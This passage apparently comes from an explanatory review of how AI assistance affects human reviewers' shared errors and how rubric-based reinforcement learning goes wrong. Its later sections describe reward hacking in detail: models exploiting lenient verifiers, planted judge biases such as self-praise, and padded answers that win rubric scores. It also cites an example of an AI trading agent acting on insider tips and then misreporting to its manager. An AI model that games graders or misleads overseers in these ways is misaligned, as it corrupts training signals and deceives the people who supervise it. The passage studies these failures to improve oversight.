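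Gemini's help raised the committees' overall accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5%. But their accuracy on the cases Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, and the correlation between their errors and Gemini's rose from about 0.41 to 0.68. Similarly, the invented critic in the previous section made reviewers more accurate on average but let more of the system's own errors through.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the committee's role. If its answer is the only check, 64.5% is better than 62.5%, and the overlap with Gemini doesn't matter. If a developer already uses Gemini as an automatic check and relies on people to catch what it misses, the helped committee is worse, because it and Gemini both miss errors on 28.6% of items instead of 23.4%. The same risk exists when the critic is closely related to the system under review, as CriticGPT was to ChatGPT.

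If a developer could choose the human answer only where it was better, Sonnet and unaided committees would together be right on 78.0% of the items. With helped committees, the ceiling would be about 72.4%. But nobody knows in advance which answer to choose. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing, and even the best rule for each did 0.3 points worse on average than using the better single source. Part of the loss caused by the help was therefore a potential gain that developers can't yet achieve.

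### Could differences between the raters explain this?

Shi and colleagues describe these results as observational. They collected data on the conditions in separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records do not establish that they assigned people at random. Within each dataset, different people worked in each condition, so those who had Sonnet's help may have been less able than the others.

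But the helped committees did better on the items Sonnet got right, whereas less able people should have done worse on everything. The same pattern appeared with Gemini and a different form of help. A difference between the groups could produce this pattern only if it made people's answers resemble a model's, as might happen if more people in the helped groups had also consulted an AI system on their own.

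The comparison could also understate the effect of help. Some unaided raters may have used AI tools, except on the robot tasks, where the instructions prohibited outside help. If they did, their errors would already have resembled a model's.

Mistakes in processing the data nearly produced misleading results. On one dataset, some older ratings initially gave unaided committees about seven votes per question and helped committees about three, which made unaided people look better than they were. On another, the software discarded a quarter of the unaided ratings, but almost none of those made with Gemini's help, because people had typed their answers in an unexpected format. Shi and colleagues found and corrected both problems, which show how easily the size of such an effect can change.

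The model in the comparison also does not match the advice that people saw. Shi and colleagues counted Sonnet as wrong when the most common of five separate answers was wrong, but a rater may have seen different candidates. On the two factual datasets, the comparison model could search the web and the assistant couldn't. So 20.6% is how often people were right on items where Sonnet, working separately, was wrong, which is not exactly the rate at which they resisted bad advice.

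### Where did the corrections disappear?

Shi and colleagues do not report accuracy on Sonnet's errors for each dataset, but their other results give some idea of where the loss occurred. The table shows how many of Sonnet's errors unaided committees corrected on the 3,163 test items, which indicates how much accuracy could have been lost.

| Dataset and task | Sonnet alone | Committee alone | Committee with Sonnet's help | Sonnet's errors corrected by unaided committees |
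|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench (cultural facts) | 73% | 71% | 72% | about 134 |
| Attune (which reply a user preferred) | 53% | 46% | 50% | about 70 |
| Liar's Bench (deceptive messages) | 47% | 47% | 42% | about 55 |
| SafeAgent (unsafe robot tasks) | 78% | 85% | 83% | about 51 |
| BBEH-Safety (reasoning puzzles) | 49% | 40% | 42% | about 27 |
| FACTS (facts to look up) | 81% | 80% | 53% | about 24 |
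| SHADE-Arena (sabotage by AI agents) | 69% | 60% | 66% | about 17 |
| Diff-Aware (bias and fairness) | 85% | 38% | 69% | about 4 |

Across all items, Sonnet's help reduced the number of corrections by about 44%. No single dataset supplied more than about 35% of the corrections in the table, so the loss almost certainly came from several datasets. The loss also doesn't depend on the large datasets, because when Shi and colleagues weighted all eight datasets equally, individual raters with Sonnet's help were still 12.6 points less accurate on Sonnet's errors than unaided raters.

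Overall accuracy fell most on FACTS, but that drop can explain few of the lost corrections because there were only about 24 to lose. Sonnet with search correctly answered most of the questions that people newly got wrong. The version that helped them could not search, and its wrong suggestions may have discouraged people from looking up the answer. So people seem to have over-relied on a weaker assistant than the one in the comparison.

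On Liar's Bench, unaided committees were right on about 28% of the test items that Sonnet got wrong. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but the correct answer was also on the screen, only 11% of the assisted responses that chose a candidate answer chose the correct one. On Attune, the corresponding figures are about 36% and 16%. The figures in each pair aren't strictly comparable, because the first describes committees and the second individual responses. But they suggest that Sonnet's help kept people from correcting many of its mistakes in judgements about deception and users' preferences. People favoured Sonnet's preferred answer even though the interface did not show which one it preferred, perhaps because Sonnet wrote a more convincing rationale for it.

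In one item from Liar's Bench, an AI trading agent buys shares after repeated insider tips, then tells its manager that it considered the tips but did not act on them directly. The dataset labels the report honest because it discloses the tips, though this is debatable. All three unaided raters judged it honest. Sonnet suggested that the agent was trying to obscure the true basis for the trade, and all three raters who saw this suggestion judged the report deceptive. They were less confident than the unaided raters, so they seem to have followed the model despite doubts. Gemini made the same mistake as Sonnet.

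This was part of a wider pattern. In the insider-trading items, Sonnet wrongly flagged 31 honest reports that unaided committees judged correctly, while the committees made the opposite error only twice. People would correct fewer of Sonnet's false alarms if they read its reasons first.

In SafeAgent the danger is the opposite, because Sonnet tended to accept tasks that the robot should refuse. Among tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, committees correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet correctly refused only two that committees accepted. People became more lenient with Sonnet's help. Their accuracy on detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2%, while their accuracy on safe plans rose. This drop is the most direct sign of harm to safety in the experiment, but only 11 people provided the unaided ratings for SafeAgent, so a few unusually cautious raters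 could have affected it.

Help was clearly worth having on Diff-Aware, whose questions draw on legislation and medical sources. Unaided committees did poorly on these questions and corrected only about four of Sonnet's errors, so they had few corrections to lose by following Sonnet. With help, accuracy rose by more than 30 points. Accuracy also rose slightly on the reasoning puzzles and by several points on the sabotage transcripts, but people may still have missed errors there that they would have corrected without help. The same is true of CulturalBench, where overall accuracy hardly changed and unaided people corrected the most errors.

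Help from a model can also lead people into errors that the model itself avoids. One FACTS question asked for a Danish film director whose birth year had a certain relation to those of two other people. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the interface displayed only smaller questions, some with answers filled in. Each of the three raters built on a different one of those answers and arrived at a different wrong director. Comparing their answers would at least show that they disagreed. On the insider-trading item, a comparison would not reveal the error, because all three raters agreed on the wrong answer.

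Apart from CriticGPT's programmers, the people in these experiments were mostly crowdworkers without special expertise in the subject. A misleading critic could reduce accuracy more for a doctor who would have asked about blood thinners without help, just as a wrong verdict could for practised fact-checkers. But a doctor may also notice sooner that the critic has missed something, and be more willing to overrule it. We can't tell from the experiments with crowdworkers which effect is larger.

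## Does the same assistant make different reviewers wrong about the same cases?

Reviewers who follow an AI assistant can come to share more mistakes with the assistant and fewer with each other. Suppose three trainee doctors all tend to mistake harmless lumps for cancer. An assistant that is right about most of those lumps will correct many of the trainees' shared mistakes. It will introduce new shared mistakes only where it is wrong and several of them believe it. Whether their errors overlap more or less than before depends on which effect is larger.

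*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. It reports two preregistered experiments at a large teaching hospital in China with 576 medical trainees who were new to reading scans. All of the trainees attended an hour's lecture on lung disease and a 25-minute video workshop on ten real cases, then judged 30 new CT scans, half of which showed cancer, and rated their confidence in each judgement. Laboratory examination after surgery had confirmed the cancers, and the benign nodules had shown no significant change over three years, so the right answers didn't rest on expert opinion.

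The AI system outlined the nodule in green and displayed a probability of cancer along with seven measurements, such as the nodule's volume and location. If a probability of 50% or more counts as a prediction of cancer, the AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

In the first experiment, He and colleagues randomly divided 336 trainees into four groups of 84. One group had AI help only in the workshop, one only while judging the 30 scans, one at both stages and one at neither. This design separates the effect of learning with the AI from the effect of having its help while judging scans.

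### Two measures of shared mistakes

To calculate their common-error index, He and colleagues counted, for each scan a trainee got wrong, how many others in the same group also got it wrong. They averaged these counts over each trainee's mistakes, and then averaged the results over the group.

For the dependence penalty, they formed every possible committee of three within a group and took the majority's diagnosis. (The trainees never conferred, so the committees exist only in the calculation.) If the members' accuracies are p₁, p₂ and p₃ and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

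P = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃) + p₁(1 − p₂)p₃ + (1 − p₁)p₂p₃

The penalty is P minus the committee's actual accuracy.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, a committee of A, B and C judges ten scans before and after training.

| Scan | Who is wrong before training | Who is wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A and B |
| 3 | A and C | A and C |
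| 4 | B | nobody |
| 5 | C | nobody |
| 6 to 10 | nobody | nobody |

Before training, each member is right on 70% of the scans. If their errors were independent, the majority would be right on 78.4%, but at least two members are wrong on scans 1, 2 and 3, so it is right on only 70%, a penalty of 8.4 percentage points. After training, each member is right on 80%, but the majority still fails on the same three scans. Independent errors would give 89.6%, so the penalty has risen to 19.6 points. The common-error index, however, has fallen from 1.11 to 1, because there is no longer a scan that all three members get wrong. The majority fails when two members are wrong, so a third mistake on the same scan raises the index without lowering the majority's accuracy.

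The index also falls whenever people make fewer mistakes. If 84 people each misjudged a random third of the scans, about 28 others would share each mistake.

### What help did to the trainees' errors

The last column of this table allows for that. It shows 83 times the group's error rate, which is roughly what the index would be if all scans were equally hard and the errors were independent.

| AI help | One trainee right | Committee right | Committee right if errors were independent | Dependence penalty | Common-error index | Index expected by chance |
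|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 points | 47.1 | 27 |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 points | 41.3 | 24 |
| While judging only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 points | 25.7 | 20 |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 points | 21.2 | 16 |

All 84 trainees had the same assistant while judging, and it cut the dependence penalty from 0.051 to 0.023, contrary to the worry that shared tools lead reviewers to make the same mistakes. The index fell by 45% while the error rate fell by only 24%, so the remaining mistakes were also more scattered.

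There is some support for this worry when trainees had help only in the workshop, because the penalty rose to 0.064. He and colleagues conclude that this kind of help makes errors more alike, but the evidence is weaker than the penalty suggests. By the index, the errors were no more alike than those of trainees with no help (about 1.7 times the chance level, compared with 1.8 times). As with the invented committee, the members improved more than their majority vote did, but the committees still did better than committees with no help.

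The penalty also rises by only 1.3 points, or less than half a scan out of 30. He and colleagues report that the rise is statistically significant, but their test compares 5,000 random draws of committees from the same trainees, so more draws would make the result look more certain without adding any trainees or scans.

The averages do not show that help at only one stage reduced false alarms but increased missed cancers. Committees without help wrongly diagnosed cancer in 41.5% of the benign scans and missed 17.5% of the cancers. Help only while judging cut false alarms to 13.2% but raised missed cancers to 21.6%. With workshop help alone, the rates were 30.3% and 23.0%. Only help at both stages reduced both kinds of error, to 13.2% and 9.1%. So a falling penalty does not guarantee that reviewers catch more of the most serious errors.

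The harm from overlap also depends on how an organisation combines its reviewers' judgements. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) gives the example of two judgements that are each wrong 20% of the time. If harm follows only when both are wrong, it occurs 4% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones. If one wrong judgement is enough to cause harm, fully shared errors reduce how often it occurs from 36% to 20%. A hospital that orders more tests whenever any reader suspects cancer would therefore miss more cancers if its readers shared misses, but would order fewer needless tests if they shared false alarms.

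### Does the effect last after the help ends?

The second experiment had 240 trainees in three groups of 80, and everyone judged the last 15 scans without help. One group never had AI help. Another had full help on the first 15 scans. The third had reduced help in the workshop, seeing the nodule and the probability of cancer but not the other measurements.

| Earlier AI help | One trainee right | Committee right | Dependence penalty | Common-error index | Index expected by chance |
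|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 82.1% | 5.2 points | 31.9 | 18 |
| On the first 15 scans | 87.7% | 93.2% | 2.6 points | 18.4 | 10 |
| Reduced help in the workshop | 82.4% | 86.1% | 5.8 points | 29.4 | 14 |

The trainees who had help on the first 15 scans did much better after the help was removed, so they had learned something they could use alone. However, their index fell roughly in proportion to their errors, which is little evidence that their remaining mistakes were more scattered. Their penalty halved, but overlap harms a committee less when its members seldom err.

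Reduced help in the workshop raised the penalty slightly, as full workshop help had in the first experiment. This time the index was also higher, at about 2.1 times its chance level compared with 1.8 times for trainees without help. But with only 15 scans, one or two awkward ones could produce such a difference.

He and colleagues suggest that trainees who had AI help while judging compared the AI's reading with their own attempt and so each refined a personal approach, whereas the workshop gave everyone the same examples to absorb. This explanation is plausible, and *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) raises a related concern that people who repeatedly see an algorithm's advice may adopt its biases. But He and colleagues did not measure how the trainees reasoned, and the trainees without AI help had also watched the same ten cases.

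### How the AI could remove shared mistakes without imposing its own

If the trainees in the first experiment had copied every verdict, each would have been right on 83.3% of the scans, and so would every committee. The penalty would have been about 9 points, the highest in the experiment.

Participants were selective about when they disagreed with the AI. Those who had help only while judging disagreed with it on 23% of the scans it got right and 67% of the scans it got wrong. Because each scan had only two possible diagnoses, anyone who disagreed with a wrong diagnosis was right.

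The trainees must have followed the AI more readily when it was right than when it was wrong. If they had copied it at random, they would have had to copy it on about half of the scans to raise their accuracy from 67.8% to 75.5%, and they would have been right on at most half of the scans it got wrong. They were right on two-thirds of those. The AI corrected many of the false alarms the trainees had in common, while its own mistakes misled only some trainees.

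This is very different from Shi and colleagues' results, where assisted committees were right on only about a fifth of the model's errors. The trainees could see the whole scan, could win a cash prize for accuracy, and got numbers from the AI instead of a written argument. They may also have been well placed to correct the AI. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses found that people often knew the right answer when AI failed.

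But five AI errors are a small basis for any conclusion. An average of two-thirds could mean that the AI misled a different third of the trainees on each of the five scans, or that it misled nearly everyone on one or two. He and colleagues also don't report how trainees without help did on those five scans, so we can't tell how many the AI misled.

They do claim that workshop help made trainees better at rejecting the AI's errors later. But this result appears only when a verdict counts as cancer at a probability of 95% or higher. A scan marked as 90% likely to be malignant then counts as benign, and a trainee would be unlikely to read it that way. With the ordinary 50% threshold, trainees with and without workshop help rejected wrong verdicts about equally often.

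### What if the assistant were more persuasive?

A simple model shows how the result could reverse. Let q(x) be the proportion of unaided reviewers who get item x wrong, and let m(x) be 1 if the AI is wrong on it and 0 otherwise. Each reviewer copies the AI with probability a, and otherwise judges alone. The proportion who get x wrong is now (1 − a)q(x) + a·m(x). As in Eckhardt and Lee's model of software, the excess joint error of two reviewers is the variance of this proportion across items:

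(1 − a)²Var(q) + a²Var(m) + 2a(1 − a)Cov(q, m)

The first term is what remains of the mistakes people already shared, and it shrinks as they copy the AI more. The second comes from the AI's mistakes and grows as they copy more. The third is positive if the AI tends to fail on the items that people find hard, in which case its help does less to spread their errors across different items.

For example, suppose half of all items are easy and half are hard. Without the AI, 10% of reviewers get each easy item wrong and 50% get each hard item wrong. The AI is wrong on 10% of the easy items and 10% of the hard ones.

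| How often reviewers copy the AI | One reviewer wrong | Excess joint error | Majority of three wrong | AI errors the majority corrects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 30% | 4.0 points | 26% | 74% |
| 30% of the time | 24% | 2.8 points | 18% | 49% |
| 80% of the time | 14% | 5.9 points | 11% | 6% |
| Always | 10% | 9.0 points | 10% | 0% |

Up to a point, copying the assistant makes reviewers' errors more independent. When the copying rate exceeds about 62%, their errors overlap more than they did without help. Individuals and committees both keep getting more accurate as copying increases, so a developer that tracked only accuracy would see steady progress even as its reviewers stopped correcting the AI.

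Such a developer might even encourage copying. In the advice-taking model of *Beyond AI advice* (2026), accepting advice freely can help people even when they are poor at telling good advice from bad, provided the AI is more accurate than they are. An adviser's flaws may also go unnoticed when its users become more accurate. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions, some of them with an assistant designed to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events happen. Both this group and a group with a well-designed assistant were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group with a weaker model.

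Reviewers are also likely to copy more when they can't check the advice. A trainee can look at the scan again, but a reviewer with an hour to judge a large codebase can't read all of it. And if nobody tells reviewers the right answers, they may overrate an adviser that shares their mistakes, as participants did in Pescetelli and Yeung's experiments. With two possible answers, someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with an independent adviser who is right 90% of the time on only 66% of questions, but will agree with an adviser who makes exactly the same mistakes on every question.

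### How far do people follow one adviser in other fields?

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) found that people with AI advice converged on similar answers. Individuals became more accurate but lost some of the knowledge they had that the AI lacked. In simulations based on the experiments, groups with AI help did far worse than groups without it, the opposite of what He and colleagues found. Group size may matter here, as it did for the invented panels of three and thirteen reviewers.

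On the other hand, people often follow AI less than they should. Bennouna (2026) estimates in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* that people in one dataset gave AI information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, even though the help raised their accuracy by 21 points. Bennouna also describes how people who trust the AI more can count the same evidence twice. If a reviewer and the AI rely on the same misleading evidence, the reviewer may take their agreement as confirmation. A more capable AI can then make the reviewer less accurate.

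*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for signs that AI errors had spread to users of Metaculus, a forecasting website. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the crowd's forecasts moved towards those of AI models. But they also moved towards the truth, and after allowing for that, Spiro found no clear influence of AI.

This is weak reassurance. Spiro calculated that the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. The later forecast was the first one recorded after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for barely two months. The AI forecasts came from models released well after that. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and the crowd's forecast is a median, so a minority who copied an AI would hardly change it.

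Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT, the forecasters' biases across five subject areas already resembled those of the AI models, with a correlation of 0.87. This result is relevant to the covariance in the model above. Five areas is a very small sample, but if the resemblance is real, AI help would leave many of the forecasters' shared mistakes in place.

### Similar answers and similar mistakes

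Some studies measure only whether people agree more after they see advice. *(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 643 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Machine advice made their estimates both more accurate and more consistent with each other. People may have converged on the truth, or they may have ended up sharing a smaller error.

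The difference matters when someone averages the estimates. Atwell and Twyman (2023), in *Metawisdom of the Crowd*, use a standard identity for this:

(crowd's error)² = average of (individual errors)² − average of (distances from the crowd's mean)²

Suppose that an apartment is worth $1 million and three people guess $700,000, $1 million and $1.3 million. They are off by $200,000 on average, but their mean is exactly right. After all three receive the same advice, they guess $1.1 million, $1.15 million and $1.2 million. They are now off by $150,000 on average, and so is their mean. The advice has made the individual guesses more consistent and, on average, more accurate, but it has made their mean less accurate.

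Similar wording is an even poorer guide to shared errors. Two programmers who keep the same CriticGPT comment will submit identical sentences even when the comment is correct. Two reviewers can also reach the same wrong verdict in different words. If a critic doesn't mention that a question about blood thinners is missing, several doctors may overlook the omission without sharing any phrase in their reviews. To find shared errors, a researcher needs items with known answers and a record of which reviewers got each one wrong, as He and colleagues had for their 30 scans.

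## What happens when many domains are graded with the same kind of rubric?

Reviewers who disagree with an assistant's advice can still record their own verdict. They have less freedom with a rubric, because it determines which qualities count towards the score. If the same process produces the rubrics for medicine, code and science, a quality that it tends to omit may go unscored in all three fields.

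Most experiments on this question use AI models as graders. These experiments matter for human review because they can show what a rubric misses even when the grader applies it correctly.

### How a rubric score goes wrong

Some rubrics include criteria with negative weights, which describe things an answer shouldn't do. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine positive and negative criteria in a score between 0 and 1:

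R = [ Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) ] / Σ |wₖ|

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the verifier decides the criterion's description fits the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The sum marked + covers the criteria with positive weights, and the sum marked − covers those with negative weights. An answer scores higher if it does what the positive criteria describe and avoids what the negative ones describe.

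Suppose an answer about the sore knee recommends ibuprofen, gives the dose and mentions stomach upset, but leaves out the daily limit and doesn't ask about other medicines. As before, the rubric awards 5 points for a suitable painkiller, 3 for the dose and daily limit, and 2 for common side effects. An improved rubric also deducts 5 points for recommending a drug without asking what else the person takes.

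| Verifier and rubric | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient verifier, original rubric | (5 + 3 + 2)/10 | 1.00 |
| Accurate verifier, original rubric | (5 + 0 + 2)/10 | 0.70 |
| Accurate verifier, improved rubric | (5 + 0 + 2 + 0)/15 | 0.47 |

The lenient verifier misreads a criterion and gives full marks for the dose and daily limit when the answer contains only the dose. A better verifier corrects this error and lowers the score to 0.70. No verifier can lower it further to 0.47 using the original rubric, because that rubric omits the question about other medicines. A doctor using it would also give 0.70. She might well think of blood thinners, but the rubric has no line for recording the problem.

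A rubric can also include the right criterion but word it badly. In an example from *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a criterion asks for a definition of convergence but leaves the meaning so vague that a wrong definition passes. Vague wording blurs the line between the two faults, since a strict reader might reject the wrong definition even though the criterion doesn't require it. (Yang and colleagues use answers like this one to repair rubrics before training.)

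### Training on rubrics in medicine and science

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to score well on rubrics. They trained it separately on 12,519 medical questions and 19,806 science questions. In each domain, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024, and another used a strong verifier, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The other training settings were the same.

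A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the trained model's answers with the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the training verifier had started marking as met since the previous check. They then calculated the share of these criteria, weighted by points, that all three panel models judged unmet.

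| Training run | Verifier's agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the whole panel rejected | Change in overall quality, judged without the rubric (1 to 7 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak verifier | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% | −2.3 |
| Medicine, strong verifier | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | −1.0 |
| Science, weak verifier | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% | −1.7 |
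| Science, strong verifier | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend | −0.3 |

With the weak verifier, the share of wrongly credited gains rose in both domains. Training rewards whatever the verifier accepts, so the model learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes. This is called reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without getting better at the task. Larger models did no better. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of wrongly credited gains again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

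These percentages cover only new credits, so they may have risen partly because genuine improvements were running out. But the panel's own scores support the main conclusion. With the weak verifier, they peaked around the middle of training in both domains and then slipped. The verifier's scores kept rising until near the end, so a developer who watched only those would have had no reason to stop training.

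Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak verifier improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450, though it still scored higher than it had at the start. The model trained with the strong verifier reached 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training verifier gave credit and the whole panel refused it. In 36.0% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some, like the missing daily limit in the example above. In 34.6%, the verifier credited something the answer never stated. In the other 29.4%, it accepted a related idea, or a mention of the right topic, in place of the exact claim. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but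 the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both verifiers, in both domains and throughout training.

### The same judges with and without the rubric

The strong verifier reduced misreadings but couldn't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. To find out how much those gaps mattered, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three panel members to compare the trained model's answers with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without it. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

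The same three models gave both sets of verdicts, so more capable judges can't explain the difference. Without the rubric, they rated the trained model's answers about one point more complete on a seven-point scale, but nearly one point less accurate, one point less relevant and almost three points less concise. Typical answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The content of the rubrics offers a likely explanation. In a sample of 500 questions, criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. A presence criterion might reward an answer for listing three symptoms or advising the user to see a doctor. During training, the weighted share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and for safety disclaimers alone it rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Performance on the criteria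 about errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it might mislead. Giving a model points for each listed fact and deducting few for anything else encourages longer answers. The longer answers contained more false claims, but when Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at different stages of training, meeting more presence criteria (those that give points for including a listed fact) had almost no relationship with the proportion of claims that were false. The extra errors seem to have come mainly from making more claims, rather than from each claim being less reliable.

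The experiment may overstate how much worse the trained model became. The "rubric-free" judges still had a kind of rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues asked them to rate completeness, accuracy, conciseness, relevance and safety before giving an overall score. They also told the judges to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. This is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it penalises what the trained model had learned to do. The experiment therefore shows that capable judges reverse their verdict when their criteria change, but it is weaker evidence about which answers a patient or doctor would prefer.

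For human review, the reversal is the more worrying part. The panel members could recognise padding and errors, yet they favoured the padded answers when they graded by the rubric. Doctors who used the same rubric might also favour padded answers, and they would agree with each other in doing so. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this with people, who may be more willing than a model to mark down an answer for a reason the rubric doesn't mention.

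### Did medicine and science fail for the same reason?

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the nearly identical mix of verifier mistakes in medicine and science reflects fundamental limits of grading by rubric, not the blind spots of one model. If so, reviewers in any field that uses rubrics could expect similar failures. But several features of the experiment would have made the two fields look alike anyway.

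The medical and science rubrics both came from one collection, RubricHub. If criteria with several parts are about equally common in the two sets, mistakes about such criteria will also be about equally common in both fields.

Mahmoud and colleagues also had a single model, GPT-5.4, write a sentence explaining each failure, and instructed it to make the sentence "100% domain-agnostic", with no mention of the topic or any medical condition. A smaller OpenAI model then sorted the sentences into categories. If a verifier confused two drugs with similar names, GPT-5.4 would write only that the verifier had accepted a related concept as equivalent, and it would describe a confusion of two chemical reactions the same way. The procedure therefore removed most of the differences between the fields before the sentences were sorted.

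The result is still informative, because the instruction ruled out subject matter but did not fix the proportions of each kind of mistake. If medical mistakes had mostly involved criteria with several parts, and science mistakes had mostly involved loose matching, the percentages would have differed. But the verifiers and the model that described their mistakes all came from OpenAI, and Mahmoud and colleagues gave every grader the same prompt and ran each configuration only once.

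The verifier's failures in the two domains differed more in frequency than in kind. Before training, the verifier, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited 19.8% of criteria in science and 10.3% in medicine, according to the panel's majority. A shared verifier with the same kinds of weakness in two fields can therefore wrongly credit criteria nearly twice as often in one as in the other.

No humans graded answers in the main experiment. Medical and science experts judged about 3,200 pairs of answers and criteria in each domain, but only to check the panel, and the pairs came from different questions, with answers from older models. Agreement with the medical experts was measured by macro-F1, which gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9 out of 100, and the strong training verifier scored 80.2. So when the panel rejected credit that the strong verifier had given, the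 experts might have sided with either. The weak verifier scored 76.3, so the panel's objections to it have somewhat more support.

HealthBench provides a partial check because physicians wrote its rubrics independently of RubricHub. Presence criteria still carried 76.1% of the weight, and the trained model's rubric score still rose while rubric-free judges rated its quality lower. But overall quality fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the RubricHub questions. On 33% of the HealthBench questions with clear verdicts, rubric-based judges preferred the trained model while rubric-free judges preferred the original, compared with 70% of the RubricHub questions. The tilt towards presence therefore isn't limited to machine-written rubrics, though it seems to do less harm where physicians include more penalties.

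A better test of a shared cause would give some medical and science graders rubrics from a common source, give others rubrics written by their own field, and compare how similar the two fields' errors were in each case. Mahmoud and colleagues had no such comparison group, so their results are consistent with a shared rubric source giving both fields the same weakness, but also with any rubrics in those fields having that weakness.

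### Planting the same bias in two domains

A researcher can be more certain about the cause of a fault after putting it there deliberately. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this with an AI judge in two domains, instruction following and health. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, using the score

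biased score = clean score + 0.5 × b

where the clean score comes from an ordinary rubric-based judge, and b is 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, self-praise, a fixed format and a reassuring tone. In each run the judge favoured just one of them. Wang and colleagues kept track of both scores, so they could tell when the model had begun to gain from the bias instead of from better answers.

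| Feature that the judge favoured | Exploitation began in instruction following | Exploitation began in health |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 460 |
| Fixed format | Step 301 | Not during the run |
| Reassuring tone | Not during the run | Step 68 |

The model learned to exploit two of the four biases in both domains, and self-praise did the most damage. Training with the clean score raised the model's HealthBench result from 42.8 to 47.4 and its result on a test of instruction following from 31.7 to 33.3. Training with the self-praise bias lowered the results from the same starting points to 36.1 and 23.7. One fault in a shared judge can therefore make a model worse at two different tasks.

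The other two biases did harm in only one domain each, although the judge had the same preference in both domains. Wang and colleagues suggest that the favoured behaviour was too rare in the other domain for the model to discover it. A model answering health questions will sometimes end with a kind word, but it has little reason to when it is asked to write a list. The model might have discovered the behaviour in both domains with a longer run.

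When exploitation occurred in both domains, it also began at similar points. Wang and colleagues connect the timing with how often the favoured behaviour appeared in good answers during the first 60 steps. In both domains, the odds of finding self-praise in a successful answer were little more than half the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. Ordinary training discouraged self-praise at first, and the model took longer to learn that it was rewarded.

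We can learn only a limited amount about real biases from planted ones. The 0.5 bonus was large, since Wang and colleagues counted an answer as successful when its clean score exceeded 0.5. The biases were also less uniform across domains than their names suggest. The "particular words" bias favoured one family of words in instruction following and a set of closing phrases in health. The main experiments used a single small model.

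A human reviewer might notice such tricks more easily than an AI judge does. Five members of the team read 120 answers without knowing the scores or the stage of training, and rated how strongly each one showed the planted behaviour. All five gave the same rating on 71% of the answers, and at least three agreed on every answer. But they had a definition of the behaviour, and a reviewer whose rubric doesn't mention self-praise has no such prompt to look for it.

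### When models write the rubrics for many fields

A single process often writes rubrics for several fields, though real rubrics don't come with a planted bias. RubricHub, the source of both of Mahmoud and colleagues' domains, contains about 110,000 questions with rubrics. Medicine and science each make up 27.1%, and the rest cover instruction following, writing and chat. Li, Zhao and colleagues (*RubricHub*, 2026) used one set of general principles to guide the models that wrote the rubrics for all five fields. Shan and Shao note that methods that rely on fixed principles assume the principles transfer from one input to another.

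Li and colleagues knew that a single model has blind spots, so they merged drafts from several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Merging can supply a criterion that one model missed, but not one that they all missed. The heavy tilt towards presence that Mahmoud and colleagues found was in the merged rubrics. The last stage of the process may add to the tilt, because a model studies two excellent answers and writes extra criteria for whatever makes them exceptional, which will often be something they contain.

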